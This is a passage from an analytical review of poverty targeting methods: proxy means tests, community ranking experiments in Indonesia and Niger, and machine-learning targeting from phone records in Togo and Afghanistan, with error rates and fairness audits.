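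Such choices hardly affect the overall error rate, but they change who receives the money, which an auditor who looks only at the exclusion error would not notice. When Kidd and Wylde counted each child as half an adult, between 8 and 12 percent of the target households in Rwanda and Indonesia gained or lost a place, as did up to 16 percent in Bangladesh. In the Sri Lankan survey, only 344 of 5,619 households had a recorded value for every trait in the formula, and the way the analyst filled the gaps changed the result for up to 20 percent of households. In Indonesia, the choice of traits changed the result for up to 13 percent.

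Kidd and colleagues argue that PMTs are particularly unfair to older people, because assets reflect past income. They met a Zambian couple in their eighties who cared for a disabled son and had almost no income. The formula rejected them, almost certainly because they still lived in the house they had built while they could work, which had brick walls and a tiled roof. A university degree also raises the score of a frail person who can no longer use it. Many formulas include the age of the household's head, which corrects part of this problem, but they do not reduce the weight of a degree with age.

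The African simulations offer only weak support for a general bias against the old. At the lower poverty line, the national formulas missed 74 percent of the poor in households with elderly or disabled members, compared with 81 percent of the poor in all households. Fitting separate formulas to these households reduced the share missed to 70 percent. Errors may still be much higher for old people who live alone, since many of these households are probably large families that include a grandparent, and the average could hide the difference. *Exclusion by design* argues from individual cases and gives no error rates for elderly households, so it does not show how common the Zambian couple's problem is. Its publishers, the International Labour Office and the consultancy Development Pathways, favour benefits for everyone in a given stage of life, such as old age.

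When Brown and colleagues fitted separate formulas for rural and urban households, the traits explained less of the variation among rural households in seven of the nine countries. In Niger, for example, they explained 36 percent in rural areas and 61 percent in urban ones. Rural households therefore resemble group B, the group that was harder to predict. But rural people are also poorer on average, so a formula that includes location lowers the predictions for all of them. It can give rural areas enough places while choosing badly among rural households, and it can miss poor people in better-off areas. Kidd and colleagues object that if two households differ only in their region, the one in the poorer region is more likely to get a place, so a family's result depends on its neighbours' wealth.

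### Machine learning and noisy predictions

More flexible algorithms have changed this pattern only modestly. Random forests did well in Verme's tests, but they predicted income, and he cautions that the results may not hold for consumption, which most PMTs predict. Yamin, citing Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025) among others, says that the targeting gains from machine learning are often modest and vary from place to place.

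Yamin's own simulations suggest that the way a programme uses its predictions can matter more than the algorithm. Using data for the same nine countries, he set the poverty line so that 40 percent of people were poor. In each country he drew 500 households, fitted a model to them, and divided a budget among the remaining households, repeating this 500 times. The budget was enough to pay a tenth of the poverty line to 5 percent of the population. He compared ordinary regression with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The two predicted consumption about equally well, but payments based on XGBoost reached 11.0 percent of poor people, compared with 7.0 percent for ordinary regression.

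Both sets of payments followed the plug-in rule, which treats the predictions as exact and which Yamin proved inadmissible. The rule subtracts the same amount from every predicted shortfall and pays what is left, with the amount chosen so that the total fits the budget. Brown and colleagues had already found that predicted shortfalls can be a poor guide to payments. When they paid each household in proportion to its predicted shortfall, the Watts index, a measure of poverty that gives extra weight to the poorest, fell only from 0.067 to 0.066. Equal payments to the same households lowered it to 0.048.

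Yamin's alternative, an empirical Bayes rule, uses the predictions for all households to determine how much to rely on each one. It estimates how predicted consumption would be distributed without sampling noise, using the predictions and their standard errors, which measure how much each prediction would vary from one survey sample to another. The rule then uses that distribution to calculate the expected shortfall for each combination of prediction and standard error, and divides the budget as before.

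As a simplified example, suppose the poverty line is 1, average consumption is 1.2, and two households both have a predicted consumption of 0.4. The first prediction is precise, so the rule keeps 90 percent of its distance from the average and revises it to 0.48. The second is noisy, so the rule keeps 60 percent and revises it to 0.72. The expected shortfalls are 0.52 and 0.28. If the budget requires a deduction of 0.3 from every shortfall, the first household receives 0.22 and the second receives nothing, whereas the plug-in rule would have paid them the same amount.

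With the same regression and budget, Yamin's rule reached 12.3 percent of poor people, compared with 7.0 percent under the plug-in rule, which is the 1.8-fold gain mentioned earlier. But it also paid 6.6 percent of the population instead of 3.6 percent. These figures imply that about 75 percent of its recipients were poor, compared with about 78 percent under the plug-in rule, so it was no more accurate at identifying poor people. Among people living on less than half the poverty line, 19.6 percent received something under Yamin's rule and 12.1 percent did under the plug-in rule. But the plug-in rule's larger payments lifted more people over the poverty line.

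Among very poor households, those with unusual combinations of traits are the most likely to lose from this discounting, because the survey contains few like them and their standard errors tend to be large. The rule also helped little where the traits were weak predictors. In Ethiopia, where the regression explained only 12 percent of the variation among new households, every rule did worse than paying nobody on a measure that also penalises payments that take people above the poverty line.

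### Compared with what?

A government considering a PMT with an exclusion error of 51 percent has to compare it with other ways of spending the money. Brown and colleagues gave every scheme the same budget, equal to the total shortfall of everyone below the lower poverty line, so payments based on perfect information would have ended poverty. The poverty gap in the table is the average shortfall as a share of the poverty line, with people above the line counted as zero.

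| Scheme | Poverty rate afterwards | Poverty gap afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| No payments | 20.0% | 0.051 |
| Equal payment to everyone | 17.1% | 0.041 |
| Payments for up to three children per household | 17.0% | 0.040 |
| Payments to elderly, widowed and disabled people | 18.0% | 0.044 |
| Basic PMT | 16.3% | 0.037 |
| PMT with quantile regression | 15.5% | 0.033 |

None of the schemes brought the poverty rate below about three-quarters of its starting value. The basic PMT did only slightly better on average than a basic income (an equal payment to everyone), and it did worse in Ethiopia, Malawi and Mali. Brown and colleagues concluded that simple demographic payments do almost as well as the PMT and are easier to explain. Across the nine countries, a high exclusion error predicted a small reduction in poverty more reliably than a high inclusion error did, although officials have usually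 worried more about money going to people who are not poor.

The comparison puts the basic PMT at a disadvantage because it used the fixed cutoff. In Mali, this cutoff selected only one household, in error, so the poverty rate did not change. In Ethiopia, it divided the whole budget among 2 percent of the population. A quota would have avoided both outcomes. The quantile version is closer to what a sensible designer would do, and it reduced the poverty gap by 35 percent, compared with 20 percent for the basic income.

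Delays between surveying households and using the formula weaken the case for PMTs further. Five of the countries had surveyed the same households twice, one or two years apart, so Brown and colleagues could fit a formula to the first round and use it in the second. The basic PMT then left the poverty rate at about 19 percent, while a basic income lowered it to 17.0 percent and payments for children to 16.8 percent. Here too, much of the PMT's poor result came from the fixed cutoff. Under a quota for the poorest fifth, the delay raised the error by 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the country. Real delays are often longer. For one widely used set of poverty scorecards, an average of 3.9 years passed between the survey and the release of the formula. Kidd and colleagues found that of the Ugandan households a PMT would have selected correctly in 2011, only 55 percent would still have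 been correct choices in 2013.

*Illustrative Lessons from the Simulations Literature*, a box in the World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, replies that the nine countries are mostly "hard cases", with high poverty, small programmes and weak administration. It also calculates that, across all the versions tested, PMTs reduced the poverty rate about twice as much as demographic payments did. That ratio depends on counting weak schemes, such as payments to households hit by drought. The best PMTs lowered the rate by about 4.5 percentage points and the best demographic payments by about 3, a ratio of 1.5.

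They mainly argue that results differ so much between countries that each government should run its own comparison, using alternatives it could carry out. They cite a 2011 study by Acosta, Leite and Rigolini, which compared payments to all children or all elderly people with payments only to the poor among them in 13 Latin American countries. On average, selecting the poor reduced poverty about twice as much as paying everyone in the age group. With perfect selection, the ratio would be 2 in Nicaragua and 7.1 in Colombia. But the study assumed that means tests would miss 30 percent of the poor, which is well below the errors that PMTs produced in Africa and Asia. Other ways of choosing recipients also make mistakes. In Bangladesh and Togo, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025) found PMTs more accurate than either phone records or selection by communities.

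According to the World Bank paper, none of the nine African countries relies on a PMT alone for its main programmes. All of them first choose poor areas, and all ask communities to propose or check the recipients. A simulation can reproduce the choice of areas but not the communities' part, because a household survey does not record whom the neighbours would have chosen.

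## Field experiments that compare ways of choosing the poor

Researchers can learn whom neighbours would choose only by asking them when money depends on the answer. Two large experiments did this by randomly assigning villages to a PMT or to selection by residents. Random assignment makes the two groups of villages alike on average, so differences in the results come from the method. Unlike a simulation, such an experiment tests the fieldwork as well as the formula, and it produces a real list of names that people can object to. The researchers measured errors against a consumption survey they carried out before selection began.

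### A formula and a village meeting in Indonesia

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports an early experiment, run with Indonesia's statistics office in 640 villages. The programme paid 30,000 rupiah once, about $3 or a little more than a day's wage, to each of about 30 percent of households. The researchers worked in one neighbourhood of each village, with 54 households on average, and fixed the number of recipients in advance.

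In 209 neighbourhoods, officials recorded 49 traits of every household, and a PMT with separate weights for each district picked the recipients. In 214 others, residents met and ranked every household. A facilitator asked them which of two households was better off, then placed each further household by comparing it with those already ranked. The ranking took 1.7 hours on average, and nobody at the meeting knew how many households would be paid. The remaining 217 neighbourhoods used a hybrid. Residents ranked the households, then officials applied the PMT to the lowest-ranked ones, testing one and a half times as many households as there were places.

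| | PMT | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All households wrongly selected or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Poorer half of the poor left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Non-poor households selected | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Written complaints per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighbourhood heads who found the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |

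The PMT made slightly fewer errors when poverty was measured by consumption. Most of the community method's extra errors were payments to households not far above the poverty line. Alatas and colleagues suggest that communities may be better at finding the very poor, but the difference is 1.3 percentage points with a margin of error of nearly 8, so the experiment cannot show which method is better at finding them. When they simulated a larger transfer of 100,000 rupiah a month, the poverty rate fell from 33.9 percent to 31.5 percent with the PMT and to 32.0 percent with community ranking, a difference that could be due to chance.

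All three methods missed more than half of the poor, whereas Kidd and Wylde's simulations for Indonesia and Bangladesh had error rates of 35 to 43 percent at the same quota. The gap may have causes other than bad fieldwork. About 35 percent of the surveyed households were poor and only 30 percent received money, so even a perfect method would have missed about 15 percent of the poor. Each neighbourhood also had a fixed number of places, so the PMT could not shift money towards poorer neighbourhoods. Alatas and colleagues calculate that without this limit, its lead over the community methods would have been 6 points instead of 3.

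Residents' reactions differed much more than the error rates. Under the PMT, 57 percent of people could name a poor household that should have been on the list, compared with 38 percent under community ranking. In half of the community and hybrid neighbourhoods, only a few people invited by the neighbourhood head could attend the meeting. Residents there were just as satisfied, so attending in person does not explain their satisfaction. The hybrid was the most expensive method, but it was no more accurate than the meetings alone and drew more complaints.

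Another report called *Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a later experiment in 600 villages, in which some households had to apply for aid. This self-targeting selected poorer recipients than the PMT did, and cost less to run.

### What neighbours mean by poor

Villagers might rank households differently from the consumption ranking because they don't know what others consume, or because they mean something else by poverty. To distinguish these explanations, Alatas and colleagues asked households before the experiment to rank one another in private and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. They then compared each method's final ranking with these answers using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

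| Final ranking compared with | PMT | Community |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The PMT is more accurate if the label is consumption, and the meeting is more accurate if the label is either of the others. Among households with the same PMT score, neighbours still tended to rank those with higher consumption as richer, so they knew things about consumption that the formula did not capture. Ignorance about consumption therefore does not seem to be the main reason the two methods differ.

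The next table shows how many percentile points each trait shifts a household's rank, comparing households with the same consumption per head. A minus sign means the household ranks as poorer and is more likely to be paid. The row for couples combines the study's separate estimates for household size and the share of children.

| Trait | PMT | Community meeting | Neighbours in private |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
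| Household headed by a widow | +0.9 | −10.8 | −10.4 |
| Couple with two children, compared with a childless couple | −16.7 | +7.3 | +5.1 |
| Head with primary education or less | −10.8 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Member with a disability | −7.9 | +0.9 | −4.5 |
| Ethnic minority | +1.2 | −5.1 | −2.4 |
| Related to local leaders, or a leader | +6.2 | +5.1 | +9.2 |

Community ranking raises the priority of widows for aid and lowers that of families with children. Alatas and colleagues think that villagers consider how much a household could earn and whether it could get through a bad year. Villagers also seem to assume that people who live together save money by sharing, which consumption per head does not account for.

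Another possible explanation is that neighbours who cannot see exactly what a widow consumes fall back on what they know about widows in general, just as a regression shrinks its predictions towards a group's average. If widows were poorer on average, neighbours would rank a fairly comfortable widow too low. But the PMT includes the sex and marital status of the household's head, and it does not rank widows lower than their consumption warrants. Families with children tend to consume less per head, so shrinkage probably explains why the formula pulls their predictions down, but villagers move these families in the opposite direction. Both patterns support the view that villagers have a different idea of poverty. The evidence on education is weaker because, as Alatas and colleagues acknowledge, neighbours may treat a lack of schooling as a sign of low consumption.

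Changing the label therefore changes who counts as wrongly excluded. Suppose a programme gives its last place to a widow whose consumption is just above the poverty line, ahead of a family of four just below it. The programme has made one inclusion error and one exclusion error by the consumption standard, but it may have made none by the neighbours' standard. A PMT that chose the family would then have wrongly excluded the widow.

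The experiment does not establish which standard is right. Widows did not rate themselves as significantly poorer than other people with the same consumption, so their neighbours' view of them does not simply reflect how they see themselves. Meetings also do not always reproduce what residents think in private. Residents asked alone ranked households with a disabled member as poorer, but the meetings gave such households no advantage.

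### Connections and little-known households

In Indonesia, local leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money after an open community meeting than under the PMT. The error rate of community ranking was the same whether leaders met alone or everyone could attend. Both findings are evidence against the common objection that leaders will use community ranking to reward their relatives.

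*Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2021) reports an experiment within a national programme in Niger, where recipients stood to gain much more. They got 10,000 CFA francs (about $17) a month for two years, roughly $400 in all. The researchers randomly assigned 318 villages to selection by a PMT, by a second formula that predicted food insecurity, or by community ranking. For the ranking, each village chose three committees of five people: one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and one of other residents. The committees worked separately, and the programme averaged their rankings.

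The committees did little better than a lottery at choosing households with low consumption. Of the households they chose, 85 percent were below the national poverty line, and so were 85 percent of those they passed over. For the PMT, the figures were 93 and 80 percent. The households the committees chose did have lower incomes, fewer possessions and fewer animals, so the choices were far from random. In their neighbours' view, 62 percent of the households the committees chose were very poor, compared with 34 percent of the rest. The PMT's figures were nearly the same, at 59 and 33 percent, so community ranking did not have the advantage by local standards that it had in Indonesia.

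Committee members also favoured themselves. Their households were 12 percentage points more likely to be selected than others with similar consumption, food supplies and possessions. The women's committee showed no clear favouritism, but the other two did, and averaging the rankings only partly removed it. The size of the payments may explain why Niger differed from Indonesia, since people have more reason to bend the rules for $400 than for $3. But the Nigerien villages also left the ranking to small committees, so the two experiments cannot separate the effect of larger payments from the effect of using committees.

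Another bias affects people whom few others know, such as many newcomers. When Premand and Schnitzer asked households about others in the same village, respondents did not know 27 percent of the households they were asked about. Within a single committee's ranking, a poor household that everyone knew was 32 to 38 percentage points less likely to be wrongly left out than one that nobody knew. Averaging the three committees' rankings removed this gap, presumably because different committees knew different people. In Indonesia, residents almost always knew everyone on the cards, but at one meeting they did not know 19 of the 67 households, and all 19 lived in a boarding house.

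These problems affected how people judged the methods. Nearly half of respondents in Niger said that committee members tried to benefit themselves. Among households that received nothing, 65 percent wanted community ranking used again, and support for the PMT was 9 points higher. Yet these households were also 16 points more likely to say that the PMT had selected someone who was not poor, so they seem to have valued a process that their neighbours could not manipulate. Interviews with recipients alone would have shown little difference between the methods, since 99 percent were very satisfied with community ranking and about as many were with the others.

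No method could have reached most of the poor households in these villages, because 85 percent of all households were poor and the programme had places for only about 40 percent of all households. Premand and Schnitzer (2018) concluded in an earlier version of the paper, *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, that the differences between methods were small compared with the exclusion that limited funding caused.

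Follett and Henderson (2022), in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*, propose keeping the formula but changing the label it is trained on. A sample of communities ranks its households, and a model learns which weights on the usual traits best reproduce the rankings. The programme can then score households everywhere else, so most villages avoid the long meetings and their households avoid the shame of being called poor in public. The model assumes that communities rank households by a hidden score plus random noise. It is closely related to the Bradley-Terry formula behind reward models, but with normally distributed noise. On data from Indonesia and Burkina Faso, some traits received weights of the opposite sign to those in a PMT.

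A formula of this kind also picks up the communities' biases and can apply them in villages that never held a meeting. Follett and Henderson therefore estimate how much connections to leaders affect the rankings and subtract that effect from the final scores. This is sensible where leaders help their relatives. But in Indonesia, villagers ranked connected households as richer than their consumption implied, perhaps because these households can turn to relatives in a crisis. If so, the correction would remove a judgement about who needs help. The ranking data alone cannot show whether an effect reflects favouritism or a judgement of need.

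### Who is poor when the money arrives

Both experiments measured consumption around the time of selection, but programmes often pay a year or more later. *The dynamics of poverty targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2023) followed households in the Nouna district of Burkina Faso after a community ranking in 2007. Three informants in each village or urban neighbourhood helped choose the poorest 30 percent, who could then buy health insurance at half price. The researchers calculated whom a PMT would have selected, but no households were actually selected that way, so the study was not a randomized comparison of methods.

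The PMT was more accurate in 2007 when measured against consumption, but the two methods were equally accurate 12 and 30 months later. In an earlier version, *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (2020), the PMT made 14 percent fewer errors at the start and 12 percent more after a year. The published version reports only a tie at 12 months, which is the safer conclusion. The insurance discount is unlikely to have affected these results by lifting the chosen households out of poverty, because it raised enrolment by only about 1 percentage point.

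The 2020 version gives several reasons why the rankings held up better. Communities put more weight on traits that predict future consumption, and they considered possessions that typical PMTs leave out, such as movable assets. They also seemed to know things the survey had not recorded. Adding their choices to 26 household traits improved predictions of poverty a year later by 25 percent, but did not improve predictions of poverty in 2007.

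Part of the PMT's early lead may also have been artificial, because the researchers fitted the formula to a 2007 survey of 833 households that included the 675 they used to compare the methods. Any advantage from this overlap would probably have faded by 2008. In any case, a programme that pays for several years should judge errors by poverty over those years, so missing a household that soon recovers from a bad harvest is less serious than missing one that stays poor.

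### Need and benefit

A programme could also target the households that would benefit most from a transfer. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) uses a randomized cash programme in Kenya to examine whether these are also the most deprived households. According to a short account of the study, of the same title, the charity GiveDirectly made one-time payments of about $1,000 to eligible rural households, and the data cover almost 5,000 households in 653 villages. The study measured consumption, income, assets and food security.

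A household's gain from a transfer is harder to predict than its poverty, because the gain is the difference between what the household has after the transfer and what it would have had without it, and nobody can observe both. With random assignment, researchers can estimate the average gain for households with given traits by comparing those that were offered money with similar ones that were not. Haushofer and colleagues used generalized random forests, a version of random forests designed to find traits associated with large or small gains.

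Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues concluded that choosing households by deprivation alone was unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive. In their 2022 version, they made the stronger claim that it was generally unattractive even to a highly redistributive planner. They also warned in that version that simpler prediction models could lead to different conclusions.

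Whether excluding a household is an error depends on the planner's objective. Suppose a transfer would raise household P's consumption from 50 to 60, or household R's from 100 to 125 if R got it instead. If the planner maximizes total consumption, R should get the transfer, because it gains 25 and P gains only 10. If the planner maximizes the sum of log consumption, which values equal percentage gains equally, R should still get it, because R gains 25 percent and P gains 20 percent. Excluding P is an error only if the planner minimizes the sum of 1/consumption, which gives still more weight to the poor, because 1/50 − 1/60 is larger than 1/100 − 1/125.

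Elsewhere, the people in greatest need may also benefit most. In Niger, the PMT selected poorer recipients than the committees did, and the PMT recipients' food stocks grew by 0.7 months more. Selection may not explain all of that difference, because food stocks also grew by about 0.5 months more among non-recipients in the PMT villages, although this second figure could be due to chance.

Selecting by gain could also introduce a bias. A household that buys a cow may still show a benefit in the final survey, while one that soon spends the money on food may show little. A program could then pass over people too old or ill to invest because of when the researchers measured the gain.

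## Poverty predicted from phone records

In the spring of 2020, the government of Togo could not organise proxy means tests or village meetings, because both depend on people travelling from place to place with forms or cards. Its lockdown orders had stopped many people from working, and more than half of the country's 8 million people already lived below the international poverty line. Togo had no social registry, and its last census, in 2011, had not collected data on wealth. But about two-thirds of adults owned a mobile phone, and a voter register updated in late 2019 listed each voter's home area and occupation. The government used mobile phones and the register to set up Novissi, an emergency cash programme named after the Ewé word for solidarity.

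Novissi opened in April 2020 to informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. Applicants dialled in from any phone and entered their voter details. The programme paid about 510,000 people roughly $20 a month for three months by mobile money. Selecting people by occupation was a sensible way to reach those who had lost work in the lockdown, but it didn't identify poverty well. Later that year the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended Novissi to the rural poor, and needed a different way to choose recipients. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) describes the method that Aiken, Bellue and colleagues developed for the extension and measures its errors.

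### Choosing places, then people

Togo has 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. Researchers had already used satellite images to estimate the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square. Aiken and colleagues averaged these estimates within each canton, weighted by population, and the government limited the extension to the 100 poorest cantons.

To choose people within those cantons, the researchers needed survey answers to train a model on. In September 2020, interviewers phoned subscribers whose call locations suggested that they lived there. About 35 percent of the numbers led to a completed interview, and the researchers weighted the resulting sample of 8,915 people to correct for non-response. Interviewers could not measure consumption in a 40-minute call, so the researchers used a PMT score as each respondent's label. They calculated the score with weights from a national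 survey of 2018–19, so the label was itself a prediction with its own errors.

Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, mobile data and mobile money for March to September 2020. The researchers turned these records into about a thousand features per subscriber, trained a model in the same family as XGBoost to predict the label, and used it to score every active subscriber. The programme had money for 29 percent of the people who registered in the 100 cantons, and it aimed to pay those with the lowest predictions.

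Much of the information the model used was geographic. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the PMT scores, and a version that used only the locations of people's calls reached 0.35. When the researchers trained on consumption across the whole country, the two correlations were 0.46 and 0.42. Most of the other information came from calls at night, mobile data and mobile money.

A correlation of 0.46 means that the predictions account for about 21 percent of the variation in consumption, less than half of what a typical national PMT explains. Under the shrinkage formula, a household 1.5 standard deviations below the mean would get a prediction only about 0.3 standard deviations below it. Even under a quota, a poor family in a fairly prosperous district can lose its place because shrinkage moves its prediction towards its neighbours' average.

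### Errors in the countryside and nationwide

Aiken and colleagues tested the method in two settings. For the rural programme, they used the phone survey and treated the PMT score as the truth. For a hypothetical national programme, they used the 2018–19 survey, in which interviewers had measured consumption in person. In both settings, the poorest 29 percent of the sample counted as poor and the quota was also 29 percent, so exclusion and inclusion errors were equal. The table gives the exclusion errors.

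| Method | Rural programme (PMT label) | National simulation (consumption label) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest prefectures (40 large districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Asset index | 70% | 46% |
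| Ten-question scorecard | no data | 40% |
| PMT | no data | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

In the rural programme, the phone model missed 53 percent of the poor, while the other methods available to the government would have missed 59 to 78 percent. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, reports that phone records cut exclusion errors by 21 percent, which is the drop from 67 percent under canton selection to 53 percent. Compared with prefecture selection, the drop is 13 percent, but this probably understates the phone model's advantage, because the PMT score used as the truth includes prefecture as one of its traits.

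The asset index did no better than a lottery in the countryside, but this is weak evidence about asset indices in general, because the phone interview covered only ten assets, and ownership of a toilet, a radio and a motorcycle determined most of the index.

The phone model's advantage nearly disappears nationally. It missed 50 percent of the poor, canton selection missed 52 percent, and a rule that paid farm workers missed 48 percent. A PMT would have missed 37 percent, though Aiken and colleagues call this a best case, since they fitted and tested the formula on the same survey and real formulas go out of date. When they restricted the national simulation to 2,306 rural households, every method became less accurate, but the phone model again did substantially better than canton selection. Location separates rich areas from poor ones fairly well, so phone records add most where nearly everyone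 is poor and location does little to distinguish between households.

### The audit by group

Aiken and colleagues then checked whether the method treated some groups worse than others. They used the parity gap and a second measure called the rank residual:

rank residual = (predicted rank − true rank) ÷ number of households

Ranks run from poorest to richest. If a household is the 100th poorest of 1,000 and the model ranks it 300th, its residual is +0.2, and it may be wrongly excluded from aid. If a group's residuals are mostly positive, the model ranks most of its households as richer than they are.

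The researchers calculated both measures by sex, ethnicity, religion, age group, disability, number of children and marital status. They also examined a combined category of "vulnerable" people, who had at least one of five traits, such as being over 60 or having more than five children. The phone model did not systematically exclude women or particular ethnic groups, and the differences across the other categories were small. Every method had a parity gap for at least one group. The largest gaps came from selecting whole areas, presumably because ethnic and religious groups cluster in particular regions.

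This audit is broader than most aid programmes receive, but neither measure captures exclusion errors. Within a group, the positive residuals of poor members can cancel the negative residuals of richer ones. Groups A and B in the earlier example both have an average residual of zero, although the formula missed far more of the poor in B. The parity gap would detect this difference, but it can miss other errors, as groups X and Y showed.

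Aiken and colleagues audited a model for a hypothetical national programme, not the one used to select people in the 100 cantons. The phone survey had not recorded all seven traits, so they used the national survey of 2018–19 and the model trained on it.

Of the 6,171 households in that survey, 4,618 gave a phone number, and 4,171 of those had numbers that had been active in the previous three months. The audit included only these 4,171 households, which consumed an average of $2.59 per person a day. Households whose number did not match any records consumed $2.21, and those that gave no number consumed $1.75. The excluded households, about a third of the sample, consumed about 28 percent less on average than those in the audit.

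The audit used the traits of each household's head. A married woman whose husband headed the household was not counted as a woman in the comparison, although Novissi paid individuals and she could have applied in her own right. The survey also did not record which household member used the phone, so the records attached to a widow who headed her household might have been her son's. "No systematic exclusion of women" therefore means that, among households where somebody had an active phone, the model ranked those headed by women about as fairly as those headed by men.

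Aiken and colleagues restricted the evaluation to phone owners because Novissi paid only by mobile money, so people without a phone could not have been paid under any selection method. This restriction is fair for comparing methods that use the same payment system, but less fair for comparing them with a PMT, since a programme that sends interviewers to people's homes can also pay people who have no phone.

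### The filters around the model

A poor person in one of the 100 cantons had to get through several other steps to receive money. Aiken and colleagues estimated how many people passed each one:

- **Voter registration.** Applicants needed a voter card. About 87 percent of adults had one according to the electoral commission, although other population estimates put the share anywhere from 83 to 98 percent.
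- **A phone.** In 2018–19, 50 percent of rural adults owned one: 71 percent of men and 33 percent of women.
- **Recent use.** The model could score only SIM cards that had made a call or sent a text between March and September 2020. Of the SIM cards that people used to register, 27 percent had not.
- **Awareness.** People had to hear of the programme and try to register. About 40 percent of voters in the eligible cantons did.
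- **Registration.** Of the 245,454 subscribers who tried, 72 percent succeeded, after four attempts on average. The process required basic reading and some skill with phone menus.
- **Selection.** The model found 47 percent of the poor.

The table multiplies these rates to give a rough estimate of their combined effect on poor rural women and men. Only the phone ownership rate differs by sex, because the study doesn't report the rates for the other steps separately for women and men.

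| Step | Share who pass | Poor women remaining | Poor men remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Voter card | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Own phone | 33% / 71% | 29% | 62% |
| Recent use of SIM card | 73% | 21% | 45% |
| Attempt to register | 40% | 8% | 18% |
| Successful registration | 72% | 6% | 13% |
| Selection by the model | 47% | 2.8% | 6.1% |

Actual coverage was probably higher, because the filters overlap. A person who lacks a voter card may well also lack a phone, and multiplying the shares removes that person twice. The 40 percent who tried to register are a share of all voters, including those without phones, so this figure already reflects much of the effect of phone ownership. Leaving out the phone row raises the result to 8.6 percent for men and women combined.

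Phone ownership figures also overstate the barrier to registering, because people in Togo often share phones. Several people could register through one handset if each had a SIM card and a voter card. In rural areas, 77 percent of households had at least one phone, so many women without their own could borrow one. But if a woman bought a SIM card in order to apply, she could register, but the model could not score her because she had no calling history. Aiken and colleagues think that new and rarely used SIM cards explain most of the registrations that had no phone records.

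The selection step overlaps with the others too. Among poor people in the phone survey who lived in an eligible canton, had a voter card and had registered, the model's recall was 61 percent, compared with 47 percent for all poor people in the survey. This difference can arise if poor people with low scores are more likely to register. For example, suppose the model gives 47 of 100 poor subscribers a score low enough to be selected. If 40 percent of those 47 register but only 23 percent of the other 53 do, about 31 people register, and 19 of them, or 61 percent, have a low enough score.

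This would happen if poor people who apply for aid also tend to use their phones in ways that the model associates with poverty. People who tried to register were poorer than the surveyed population as a whole, with predicted consumption of $1.45 a day against $1.62. Or the model may rank people more accurately within the kind of population that hears about a programme and signs up. Aiken and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. The calculation gives about 11 percent if the last step uses 61 percent and phones are not counted twice.

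These figures show how much an audit of phone owners can miss. Suppose 29 percent of rural women and 29 percent of rural men are poor, everyone with a phone applies, and the model selects 29 percent of the phone owners of each sex. An audit of phone owners alone would find a parity gap of zero for both sexes. Among all adults, however, the programme selects 9.6 percent of women and 20.6 percent of men, so the parity gap is −19 percentage points for women and −8 for men. The audit would be correct for phone owners, but it would not show that men were more than twice as likely as women to be paid.

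Pritadrajati points out that average accuracy can rise while a programme keeps missing the same households, and estimates that 15 percent of people in Togo were at risk of being missed because nobody in their household had a phone. For a programme that pays individuals, the share at risk ranges from that 15 percent to the 67 percent of rural women who had no phone of their own.

Aiken and colleagues tracked the make-up of the phone survey sample through the stages of the programme. The share of women and the average age changed little until the model-based selection step, which suggests that even this step needed a closer look. The shift need not be an error, since poverty may differ by sex and age among registrants. But an audit of the 2018–19 households could not establish whether it was an error for the people who applied in 2020.

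### When the model and the records age

The Togo results reflect nearly ideal timing, because the researchers finished the phone survey just before the programme expanded. To measure the effect of delay, they trained a model on the 2018–19 survey and used it to rank people in the 2020 survey, once with current phone records and once with records from 2019. The share of people the model classified correctly fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, and the share of recipients who were poor fell by 5 to 7 points, a relative drop of 10 to 14 percent. With data roughly 18 months old, the phone method therefore lost nearly all its advantage over targeting whole areas.

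Some of this loss may have other causes. The pandemic had changed people's incomes and calling habits, and the older survey was national and in person while the newer one was rural and by phone. The test also understates the harm of relying on old records. Of the 8,915 phone numbers in the 2020 survey, 1,851 had not existed on the network in 2019, so Aiken and colleagues left them out and measured the loss among the remaining 7,064. A programme that relied on the old records would have had to turn away the owners of the 1,851 newer numbers, about a fifth of the subscribers surveyed, or find another way to rank them. If poor people change SIM cards more often than others, this would mainly affect poor people, but Aiken and colleagues do not report who the 1,851 were.

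### Ultra-poor households in Afghanistan

The method used in Togo grew out of work in Afghanistan, where the researchers could examine what happens to households without phones. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) studied a government programme for "ultra-poor" families in 80 of the poorest villages of Balkh province. Villagers ranked all households. Officials then visited the lowest-ranked ones and accepted those that met at least three of six conditions, such as having no productive assets, no adult male earner, or school-age children who worked for pay. About 6 percent of households qualified.

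The researchers matched 535 surveyed households to the records of one phone company and trained a model to predict directly whether a household was ultra-poor. The survey had deliberately included many ultra-poor households, which made up 27 percent of this sample. When each method selected 27 percent of households, the phone model identified 42 percent of the ultra-poor, an asset index 49 percent, and measured consumption 45 percent.

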